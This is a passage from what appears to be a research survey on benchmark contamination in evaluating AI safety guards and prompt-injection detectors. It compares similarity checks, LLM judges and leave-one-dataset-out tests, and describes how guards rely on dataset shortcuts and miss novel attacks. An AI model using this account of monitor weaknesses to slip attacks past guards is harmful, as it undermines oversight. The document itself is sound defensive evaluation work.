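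## The view that similarity checks miss important overlap

A low similarity score means only that the nearest training text is some distance away in the embedding, so the test item may still not be new to the model. A duplicate can fall below the threshold if its wording is different enough, and a threshold that works in one field can be useless in another. A model can also improve on a test item that has no duplicate in the training data by training on duplicates of other items from the same benchmark. Similarity checks are least able to catch this, because they compare items one at a time and would find no match for that item.

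The most detailed evidence for this view comes from a study of semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues published in February 2026. The study shows how hidden overlap can affect a language model's score. Because its benchmarks test reasoning and coding rather than agent safety, it does not show how much overlap has affected any guard's score.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the data they trained it on. The developers had already filtered some of this data with a tool that, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals. When one matches a benchmark, the tool checks the n-grams on both sides and deletes the document if enough of them match too. The developers concentrated on midtraining, a late stage of base model training, because earlier work suggests that models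 memorise most near the end.

The search for what this filter had missed went as follows:

1. Embed a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data (the examples that teach a base model to follow instructions). This came to about 260 gigabytes.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each test item and every embedded text, and keep the top 0.1%.
3. From these, take either the closest 100 texts or a random 100 in each of five datasets, and have a language model judge whether each one is a duplicate of the test item.
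4. Have a stronger model recheck the pairs that the first one flagged, asking whether the training text supplies the algorithm that the test problem needs.

The last two steps were only necessary for the two coding benchmarks. For the other two, the researchers inspected the closest matches by hand.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python exercises | semantic duplicates of every problem |
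| CodeForces | competition programming | semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | logic-grid puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | no duplicates, and no similarity above about 0.4 |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, while the filter concentrated on an earlier stage of training. Ordinary word matching would have found them, and the Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

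The MBPP result is convincing. For 90% of the problems, the closest match was a duplicate, and about 40% of the pairs from the top 0.1% were duplicates. The result is also unsurprising, because MBPP asks for things like a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several of those.

The 75.9% figure for CodeForces is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because their judge missed 30.4% of the pairs in which one CodeForces task covers only part of the other. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs from the two coding benchmarks. With 500 pairs per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would give 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78% of the problems at least one false duplicate, if the errors were independent. The second judge must have lowered the rate, but it would have to be very low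 for the 75.9% to be reliable. A more cautious figure is the 28.4% of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because it depends on far fewer judgements.

The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.09% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods they ran, combined, removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs (five methods) and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs (seven methods). This comparison is slightly unfair to the filters because Olmo's filter had already removed the duplicates it caught. Even so, a method that removes one MBPP pair in a thousand seems unlikely to be able to certify that a training set is clean.

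Developers still rely on similarity checks. *Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports 0% overlap with two benchmarks after comparing 13-grams in the task descriptions.

### What training on duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. For MuSR, they made duplicates by generating a new story from the logic behind a murder mystery, either leaving that logic unchanged or changing only the parts that do not affect the answer.

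The table gives accuracy in percent, with seen items before unseen ones where the two differ.

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Closest texts that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The table's semantic duplicates are the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic. When the researchers also shuffled the ZebraLogic clues and replaced the categories (colours with shapes, for example), accuracy fell to about 28% on both halves. Semantic duplicates can therefore leave a score unchanged or even lower it.

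The MuSR column shows the most serious problem for similarity checks. Accuracy on the unseen stories rose by about 20 points, as much as on the seen ones, although the training data contained no duplicates of the unseen stories. An evaluator who compared each unseen story with the training set would therefore have found no duplicate.

StepGuard's training data and ATBench have a similar relationship. StepGen follows ATBench when it samples tools and risk types, so StepGuard may have learned how such runs usually go without seeing any of the test runs. Nobody has shown that this raised StepGuard's score, but the absence of close matches does not rule it out.

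#### Is the generalisation really shallow?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches other items of the same benchmark but not a related benchmark. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than their evidence that the gains exist. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing. Its score stayed flat, but a model that scores so close to chance may not show an improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used a set of science questions, which is not very closely related to logic puzzles. They acknowledge both problems.

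On MBPP, the gains did extend to another coding test, HumanEval, where training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have become better at writing Python. The gain on unseen MBPP items was smaller, at 7.2 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

The comparison with similar texts that are not duplicates also has a weakness. It is meant to show that duplicates cause the gain and similarity alone does not. But the texts closest to MuSR had a similarity of at most about 0.4, and none was a comparable murder mystery. A stricter comparison would train the model on new mysteries from the same generator, with new logic and new answers. If accuracy still rose by 20 points, the gain would come from practice with this type of puzzle, and little of it from duplicates of particular items. Either way, a check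 for near-copies wouldn't predict the gain.

#### A more realistic dose

Half a benchmark is a lot of exposure, so the researchers also tested a smaller amount. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP item were duplicates, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 stories. They then compared the resulting model with one trained on the original 10,000.

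After ten passes through the data, the version of each model trained with duplicates scored higher on unseen stories than the other version, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The difficulty of the items cannot explain the difference, because both versions of each model started from the same point and took the same test.

I still hesitate over the word "realistic" because the rate comes from simple Python exercises, while the natural rate for MuSR in Olmo's data is zero. The Olmo 3 result also depends partly on the ordinary model's score falling with further training, from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. Measured against the five-pass score, the gain is about five points.

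Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, that shallow learning may be good enough. If developers can include all common tasks in the training data, users may not care whether the model can handle unfamiliar ones. This is partly true for guards, since a guard that recognises every common attack is useful. But attackers can choose what to write, and they have every reason to look for attacks the guard has not seen. A score that mostly reflects familiar attacks is weak evidence of how well the guard detects new ones.

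### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Texts from the same field are usually similar because they share a vocabulary and tend to cover the same few problems. Two questions about passwords may have very similar embeddings even if knowing the answer to one doesn't help answer the other.

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, had this problem while developing a cybersecurity chat model at Cisco. They suggest that embedding models were trained on relatively little security text and so miss fine distinctions within it. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for a possible match to 0.8 after finding that a lower threshold let in too many general discussions of security. They also set a maximum of 0.95, reasoning that exact matching would already have caught anything closer. A language model then judged a subset of the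 matches.

The table compares the share of test items that embeddings flagged with the share that remained after the language model's judgement. The last column is the second share divided by the first.

| Test | Training data | Flagged by embedding | Confirmed by the judge | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | OpenOrca | 90.60% | 0.8% | 1% |
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.00% | 0.6% | 2% |
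| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Alpaca | 33.20% | 2.2% | 7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Tülu 3 | 100.00% | 46.3% | 46% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) | Primus-Reasoning | 91.50% | 74.9% | 82% |

The last row is a useful check on the method because Primus-Reasoning's developers disclosed that they built it from CTIBench tasks, so the overlap is known to be real. The judge confirmed most of the flagged items in that row. The first row has almost the same share of flagged items, but the judge confirmed almost none of them. An evaluator with only the embedding results could not have told the two cases apart.

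The confirmed shares may be too low, since Weerawardhena and colleagues describe judging only a subset of the matches. This could exaggerate the contrast, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 1% and 82%. Their embedding search also leaves out matches that score above 0.95. A light paraphrase can score that high without matching word for word, so the exact search would miss it too. Their n-gram search would catch some of these paraphrases, but only if more than half of the item's words matched.

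Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different embedding model. Of the pairs they sampled with a similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates, and the share fell steeply at lower similarities. So a pair at 0.8 was probably a duplicate in their coding data, but almost certainly not one when OpenOrca was compared with school mathematics.

This makes it hard to defend a rule such as TS-Bench's 0.90 without looking at the pairs. Agent safety data are probably at least as repetitive as security questions, because the same tools for mail, files and payments keep coming up.

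#### Calibrating a threshold

An evaluator can estimate how often a similarity score indicates a duplicate in a particular dataset by judging a sample of pairs at each score level. Suppose 200 test items have a nearest neighbour at 0.80 or above, and a judge confirms 5 duplicates in a random sample of 50. The estimate for this group is 200 × 5/50 = 20 duplicates. Suppose another 1,000 items score between 0.60 and 0.80, and the judge confirms 3 duplicates in a random sample of 100. The estimate for that group is 1,000 × 3/100 = 30.

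In this invented case, more duplicates lie below the threshold than above it, even though each pair below it is much less likely to be a duplicate. An evaluator who judged only the flagged pairs would remove the false alarms but miss the roughly 30 duplicates below the threshold. That estimate is very rough because it depends on three pairs, so the sample below the threshold needs to be larger than the one above it.

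The judge needs checking as well. For a guard, the judge needs a definition of "duplicate" that suits the task. A judge that checks only for paraphrases would wrongly count StepGen's paired endings as duplicates and miss the same attack planted in two unrelated tasks.

### Retrieving candidates and judging them

NVIDIA used a larger version of this approach for its latest open models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published this October, describes a pipeline that first retrieves possible matches and then has a language model judge them. There is a cleaning step before and a removal step after:

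1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement, and strip out text templates that recur across the dataset.
2. Compare it with every question from 30 benchmarks, using both shared n-grams and embeddings of parts of the text, and keep the most likely matches.
3. Have a language model classify each match as contamination (a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method) or as harmless, and rate how severe it is.
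4. Remove the sample if the judge finds severe contamination with any question.

This division of labour is sensible. The threshold now only has to select pairs worth reading, so it can be loose. The judge takes a lot of resources to run, but it is used on only a small share of the pairs.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09% of the post-training data, but these matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The share of training data that overlaps with a test is therefore a poor guide to the share of the test that overlaps with the training data. A guard's developers should report the second figure because readers want to interpret the test score.

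NVIDIA also measured how much the judge misses. It made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Some versions had only spelling noise, and others were translations or abstract restatements. NVIDIA mixed these with a similar number of harmless questions from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, and wrongly flagged one harmless question.

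If it missed the same share of severe contamination in the real data, roughly 3,000 to 5,500 contaminated samples would remain. The true number could be higher or lower, because planted paraphrases may not resemble natural ones. If the test covered only the judge, duplicates that never reach the shortlist would add to that number.

Two of the steps would need to change for guard data. Reducing an agent run to its problem statement keeps the user's request but discards the tool results, which contain AgentDojo's attacks. Removing recurring templates prevents false matches on formatting, but in a set of synthetic runs the recurring template may be the overlap the evaluator is looking for.

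#### Discarding the whole run

After confirming a match, the developer has to decide how much to delete. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned records of agents at work into questions and answers for training other models, and one record could produce several questions. They screened both the records and the questions for n-gram and semantic matches with benchmarks. If either matched, they discarded the whole record and everything derived from it.

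The same rule makes sense for guards. Suppose a developer splits the mail run into one training example per action and finds that the forwarding call matches a test item. Deleting only that example would leave the earlier ones, which contain the same request and planted message. It would also leave StepGen's Refuse and Aware endings, which share everything up to the dangerous step.

The rule wrongly discards long runs more often than short ones. If the check wrongly flags 1% of examples and its errors are independent, a clean run with one example has a 1% chance of being discarded, while a clean run with 20 examples has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance. The filter would therefore shorten the average run in the training set, which could hurt the guard's performance on long test runs. Having a judge confirm each flag before anything is deleted would reduce this problem.

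### Comparing objects, actions and hazards separately

A single similarity score cannot show which part of a run resembles the training data. The overlap analysis for EMBGuard, another guard model, separates objects (the things acted on), action templates (the pattern of an action without its specific object) and hazards (the harms that could follow).

Applied to the mail run and the examples from the beginning, the separation looks like this:

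| Example | Object | Action template | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail run (test) | Contracts folder | send X to an outside address on the orders of fetched text | private data leaks |
| The paraphrase | same | same | same |
| The template case | project files | same | same |
| The same-risk case | hotel room | book X on the orders of fetched text | money is wasted |

For each column, the evaluator can compute the share of test items whose entry also occurs in the training data:

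overlap_c = (number of test items whose value of c occurs in training) / n,

where c is the object, the action template or the hazard. Imagine a test in which 20% of the objects, 90% of the action templates and all of the hazards are familiar. Its overall similarity to the training data might be low, since names of objects make up much of the wording. Yet nine tenths of the test would follow patterns that the guard had practised.

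Some of this overlap is appropriate, since a guard should train on the hazards it will be tested on, such as data leaks. Overlap in action templates is more concerning, particularly if nearly all training examples with a given template have the same label. The tool-name rule that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested on AgentDojo-Traj shows how well a single component can predict the label.

The evaluator can score the guard separately on test items whose templates appear in its training data and on items whose templates don't. If the guard catches 90% of the unsafe runs in the first group and 60% in the second, the average is a poor predictor of how it would handle a new attack. Checking combinations would also help, since the training data may include an object and an action but never the two together.

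The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same template. Counting "send X to an outside address" and "upload X to an outside server" as one template can give a higher overlap than counting them as two. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the guard's scores.

### Ten guardrails and newly written prompts

The evidence from guard models is less controlled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts from 21 categories of attack. These guardrails moderate chat, so the study covers prompts rather than agent trajectories. Some prompts came from public benchmarks and others were newly written.

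Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the ten guardrails, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points between the public prompts (91.0%) and the new ones (33.8%). All ten did worse on the new prompts, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that contaminated training data may have made the benchmark scores misleading.

The three figures for Qwen3Guard imply that about 10% of the prompts, or roughly 144, were new. With so few prompts, the 33.8% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is far too small to explain the fall.

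For anyone who doubts that contamination explains the gap, a better explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Someone who writes new attacks to test a guardrail will probably try to write good ones, while many public prompts are old and crude. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters too. If nearly all of the new prompts were harmful and the public ones were mixed, the 33.8% would mostly measure how often the guardrail caught harmful prompts, while the 91.0% would average its accuracy over both kinds.

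The large differences between guardrails count somewhat against this reply, since harder prompts should be harder for every guardrail. But they don't refute it, because a guardrail that flags more prompts in general would lose less accuracy on a set of disguised attacks, whatever it was trained on.

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs a guard that has certainly not trained on the public prompts or on paraphrases of them. Ideally it would have the same starting model and the same amount of training as the guard under test. Both guards take both sets of prompts, and the evaluator computes

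exposure effect = (A_public − A_new) − (B_public − B_new),

where A is the accuracy of the exposed guard and B that of the unexposed one. Suppose the unexposed guard scored 75% on the public prompts and 45% on the new ones. Its fall of 30 points would reflect difficulty, and about 27 of Qwen3Guard's 57 points would be left for exposure. If the unexposed guard also fell by 57 points, there would be no sign of contamination at all. The subtraction assumes that harder prompts cost both guards the same number of points, which is only roughly true when one of them starts near 100%.

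Benchmark developers could make this easier by writing all the prompts at once, publishing a random half, and keeping the other half private. The two halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, so a guard that did much better on the published half would very likely have trained on it or on something derived from it. But the MuSR results suggest that this test can also miss overlap. Training on duplicates of one half raised accuracy on the other half by just as much, so a guard's scores on both halves could be equally inflated. Detecting that inflation would require a test from a different source.

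## The view that whole benchmarks must be held out

Examples from one dataset share more than a subject. The same few people or the same program wrote them, usually from a handful of templates, and labelled them in similar ways. If a developer trains a guard on a random four-fifths of the dataset and tests it on the rest, the guard can score well by learning those templates and labelling habits, even when a search for near-copies finds nothing. Supporters of this view therefore keep a whole dataset or benchmark out of training and use it to test the guard.

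Suppose the mail run is one of 1,000 runs in which every planted message comes from the same invented company. A random split puts the company's name in both the training part and the test part. A guard that has learned only to flag messages with that name would catch every attack in the test part but miss every attack in a benchmark by other authors.

### Leaving out one prompt dataset at a time

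The most detailed evidence comes from detectors of malicious prompts, which usually judge a single input rather than a whole agent run. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, which first appeared in February 2026, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The 47% that are malicious include open requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model out of refusing), instructions planted in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a secret password. The rest are mostly ordinary questions, tasks and emails.

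Fomin's detector reads a language model's internal state. Llama-3.1-8B processes the prompt, and a logistic regression turns the 4,096 numbers in its last layer, taken at the end of the user's message, into a probability that the prompt is malicious. He tested this detector in two ways:

- In five-fold cross-validation, he shuffled all the prompts, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.
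- In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, he trained on every dataset except one and tested on the one left out, again taking each in turn.

For datasets D₁, …, D_K, the second method gives

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained without Dᵢ and M is any measure of performance. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, so there were 17 rounds.

| Language model behind the detector | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
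|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUC here measures how often the detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With Llama, the detector got this order wrong in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when it had not trained on the dataset.

Official test splits would not have shown how poorly the detector performs on datasets left out of training, because they come from the same datasets as the training examples. Six of the datasets have official test splits, and the detector's AUC on those splits was 0.997. The table compares its accuracy on those splits with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

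| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset, but that can hardly explain drops of 20 points. The variation between datasets is as informative as the average, because a developer who had checked only SafeGuard would have concluded that the detector generalises almost perfectly.

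The AUC gap may overstate the loss of skill. To compute the left-out AUC, Fomin pooled scores from 17 detectors, so a malicious prompt scored by one detector is compared with a benign prompt scored by another. If one detector tends to score higher than the other, pairs end up in the wrong order even though each detector ranks its own prompts well. Cross-validation mostly avoids this problem because its five detectors train on nearly the same data. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so the detectors' scales evidently differ a lot.

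This would still be a problem for someone who has to choose a threshold before seeing the data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, describes another evaluation, Gate AI, which fixes one threshold at a low false-alarm rate and then leaves out datasets to see whether it still works. It would help to report both the AUC within each left-out dataset, which needs no threshold, and the catch and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance.

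### Why datasets with a single label are the worst case

After the merger, six of Fomin's 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Together, these 11 datasets contain 61% of the prompts. In each of them, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

A detector could ignore the text of the prompts and score each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in the dataset it came from. Based on the published dataset sizes and shares, this detector would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97. A cross-validation AUC of 0.996 is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

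A detector can easily learn which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the model's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. The clue is often obvious. For example, every Mosscap prompt is malicious and comes with the same system message, with instructions to guard the password LIGHTHOUSE. A detector could classify all of them correctly just by checking for that word.

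Removing the Enron emails, one such dataset, from the training data raised the share of test emails that the detector wrongly flagged from 0.8% to 17.4%. The emails that remained in training came mainly from two collections of planted instructions, one entirely malicious and the other 95% malicious, so the detector had probably learned to treat email formatting as a sign of attack.

Agent data can have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues test on 2,653 AgentHazard runs, all of them unsafe. If a developer added these runs to a training pool, any quirk specific to how they record tool calls would predict the unsafe label. With a random split, the quirk would also appear in the test set, so the guard could score higher by relying on it.

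Including both malicious and benign prompts in a dataset reduces the problem but does not remove it. Jayavibhav is half malicious, and it had the largest fall in the table above. Across five datasets with a reasonable mix, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points. Recognising one of these datasets does not reveal the label, but its malicious and benign prompts may still differ in ways specific to that dataset, for example because its developers took them from different sources.

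### Looking for the features responsible

To find out what the detector relies on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or computer code. He then trained a detector on these features and checked how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the data and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

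rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets included, and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when each of three datasets is left out in turn, its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05. Nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts with Llama and 22 with Gemma. The Llama count depends strongly on the cut-off, and would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

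A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains password attacks, a good feature for detecting them will lose its weight when that dataset is missing. Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the detector's average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

Trying to remove information about the dataset altogether did not help either. He erased the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best distinguished the datasets, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of planted instructions and falling by 34.4 points on another. Apparently, some of the signals that identify a dataset also identify an attack.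 Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by at most about a point either way. Developers can measure the problem by holding out datasets, but they do not yet have a reliable way to fix it.

### Leaving out agent benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, ran the same kind of test on recorded agent runs. They used 9,487 runs from six sources: R-Judge, ATBench, ASSEBench, OpenAgentSafety, AgentDojo and TraceSafe, whose developers altered safe tool-calling runs to make them unsafe. For AgentDojo, Jiao and Anderson ran two small models on the tasks and labelled a run unsafe if the agent completed the planted task.

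Their guard, TACIT, works much like Fomin's detector:

1. A general language model, such as Qwen3-4B, reads the whole run once. Its own weights never change.
2. TACIT takes the model's internal state x at a middle layer, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens.
3. A logistic regression gives the probability that the run is unsafe, s = σ(u · x + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

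With Qwen3-4B, training sets only 5,121 values, which are the entries of u and the constant c. A refined version, Multi-layer, uses many layers and averages several classifiers.

Jiao and Anderson weight the training runs so that each benchmark's safe and unsafe runs count equally. This removes the single-label trap, since recognising a benchmark no longer helps predict the label. But the guard can still learn cues that separate safe from unsafe runs in only one benchmark.

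The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. The two AgentDoG columns serve as a control, since AgentDoG is a released guard that Jiao and Anderson did not retrain.

| Benchmark | TACIT, all six in training | TACIT, this one left out | Fall | AgentDoG, test runs only | AgentDoG, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 43.3 |
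| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 35.8 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.7 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 15.4 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 7.6 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 5.5 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 62.3 | 61.1 |

The AgentDoG control is useful because the two TACIT columns cover different runs. With all six benchmarks in training, only a fifth of each was available for testing, whereas a left-out benchmark could be tested in full. AgentDoG was the same model in both cases, and its average changed by only 1.2 points. The different test runs can therefore explain little of TACIT's 20.5-point fall, although they may matter more for AgentDojo and OpenAgentSafety, where AgentDoG's score changed by six or seven points.

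On TraceSafe, TACIT fell from good performance to no better than chance, which is a score of about 50. On ATBench, it fell from 94.5 to 58.7. The higher score is well above any that Zheng and colleagues report on that benchmark. A developer who had tested TACIT only on a random fifth of each benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well it handles unfamiliar runs.

Jiao and Anderson emphasise that TACIT still leads AgentDoG by 4.6 points on average when each benchmark is left out. Their margin of error of about one point for TACIT's average reflects only which runs happened to be in the six benchmarks, whereas a buyer would care more about performance on a seventh. TACIT's lead ranges from −2.6 points on ATBench to 14.7 on AgentDojo, so the average lead across the six benchmarks has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The same guard built on Llama-3.1-8B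 leads by 2.4 points, and the simplest version on that model is behind AgentDoG.

A similar result appears outside safety, in predicting whether an agent's run will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that a predictor's AUC was 0.10 to 0.26 lower on benchmarks absent from its training data. Adding a second unrelated benchmark to the training data barely helped. On AgentClinic, a set of medical tasks, the AUC was at most 0.619 with one unrelated benchmark in training, 0.623 with two, and 0.789 when AgentClinic was included. This is some evidence against the view that a broader pool of training data produces a more general guard, though three benchmarks are a small sample and two unrelated benchmarks are not a broad pool.

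The method needs one round of training for each benchmark left out. That takes minutes with a logistic regression, but Fomin warns that it could be prohibitive for models that need a lot of compute to fine-tune. It seems feasible for guards of the usual size. StepGuard's two training stages together took about eight GPU-hours, so six rounds would take about 48.

### How released guards score on other benchmarks

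Testing released guards on several benchmarks, as Zheng and colleagues did, can show whether they transfer without any retraining. The table gives some of their F1 scores.

| Guard | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSEBench, security part | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 21.8 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| AgentDoG | 68.8 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 69.8 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
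| StepGuard | 71.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 93.0 | 75.2 |

The accuracy and F1 scores imply that TS-Guard caught only about one in eight of the unsafe runs in ATBench, with almost no false alarms. AgentDoG had the opposite problem on TS-Bench-Dojo, where it caught practically every unsafe step but also flagged about 65% of the safe ones.

TS-Guard did not train on AgentDojo runs either, so its 83.5 on TS-Bench-Dojo is a score on an unfamiliar source. But Mou and colleagues prepared TS-Guard's training data and TS-Bench-Dojo together, with the same format and labeling scheme, and ATBench differs in both. TS-Guard's training on single steps cannot fully explain its ATBench score, since it does reasonably well on R-Judge and ASSEBench, which also consist of whole runs. It may do well on those two partly because their runs are much shorter than ATBench's.

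An unfamiliar format alone may lower a guard's accuracy. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which presents a guard for agents that operate computers, compares it with an earlier guard, BraveGuard, on runs from four agent programs. The new guard was more accurate by 4.0 points on Codex and 16.5 points on OpenClaw. *HazardAuditor* attributes its larger leads on OpenClaw and another program, Hermes, partly to earlier guards' poor performance when the record of a run looks different from their training data.

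Outsiders often do not know what a released guard was trained on, so a high score in this kind of comparison may come from a benchmark that was in the training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes an audit that searches detectors' training data for the opening characters of benchmark attacks. Only two detectors published enough for this search, which can only find verbatim copies. In a leave-one-out test, which retrains the guard, the developer at least knows which datasets were in training.

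### Two partial hold-outs

Zheng and colleagues did not leave out benchmarks in turn, since StepGuard trains on none of them. They ran two smaller tests.

In one experiment, a guard trained on only two of ATBench's eight risk sources, harmful user requests and indirect prompt injection, was tested on ATBench runs with the other six. Its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% for a guard trained on the same number of examples from all eight sources and 49.6% for the untrained starting model. So almost all of the gain from training carried over to risk sources the guard had not seen.

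The two-source guard also scored lower than the eight-source guard on its own two training sources, at 76.3% against 82.2%, even though it must have had more examples of each. Training on other dangers may help a guard judge familiar ones. Each guard appears to have been trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The training and test data still have a lot in common in this test. The same program generated the examples for both guards, following ATBench's categories. The scores also cannot represent ATBench as a whole, because the final StepGuard gets 71.2% on it, lower than the eight-source guard's accuracy on either group. The groups probably leave out many of the safe runs. The published figures imply that at least two thirds of the runs with familiar sources are unsafe, compared with half of all ATBench runs.

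A new risk source within one family of data lowered accuracy by about two points, while a new benchmark lowered TACIT's macro-F1 by about 20 points. The guards and measures differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but guards may have more trouble with unfamiliar data than with unfamiliar risk sources.

The other test used the 100 runs that Zheng and colleagues labelled by hand according to outcome. They chose these from Nemotron-AIQ, an NVIDIA dataset of agent runs, after training had finished. In 25 runs there was no attack, in 25 the agent resisted an attack, and in 50 it did something unsafe. StepGuard judged 82% of the runs correctly (88% of the unsafe runs and 76% of the safe ones). AgentDoG judged 57% correctly and TS-Guard 56%.

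With 100 runs, the 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. StepGuard is still clearly ahead of the other two guards, but its lead over an earlier version, which scored 75%, is uncertain. That version was trained without the developers' method for balancing safe and unsafe cases. This is the better of the two tests because the runs come from a source unconnected with StepGen. The labels are less independent, since StepGuard's developers assigned them using the rule that StepGuard had learned.

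### When a relative of the benchmark stays in training

A benchmark left out of training can still resemble the training data. TACIT's two smallest falls were on R-Judge and ASSEBench, and each stayed in the training data when the other was left out. *DRAFT* (2026), which trained a guard on one dataset and tested it on others, describes the two benchmarks' runs and risks as so similar that training on one and testing on the other is close to an ordinary test on familiar data. A guard given ordinary fine-tuning on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, but one fine-tuned on AuraGen gave nearly the same verdict on everything in ASSEBench.

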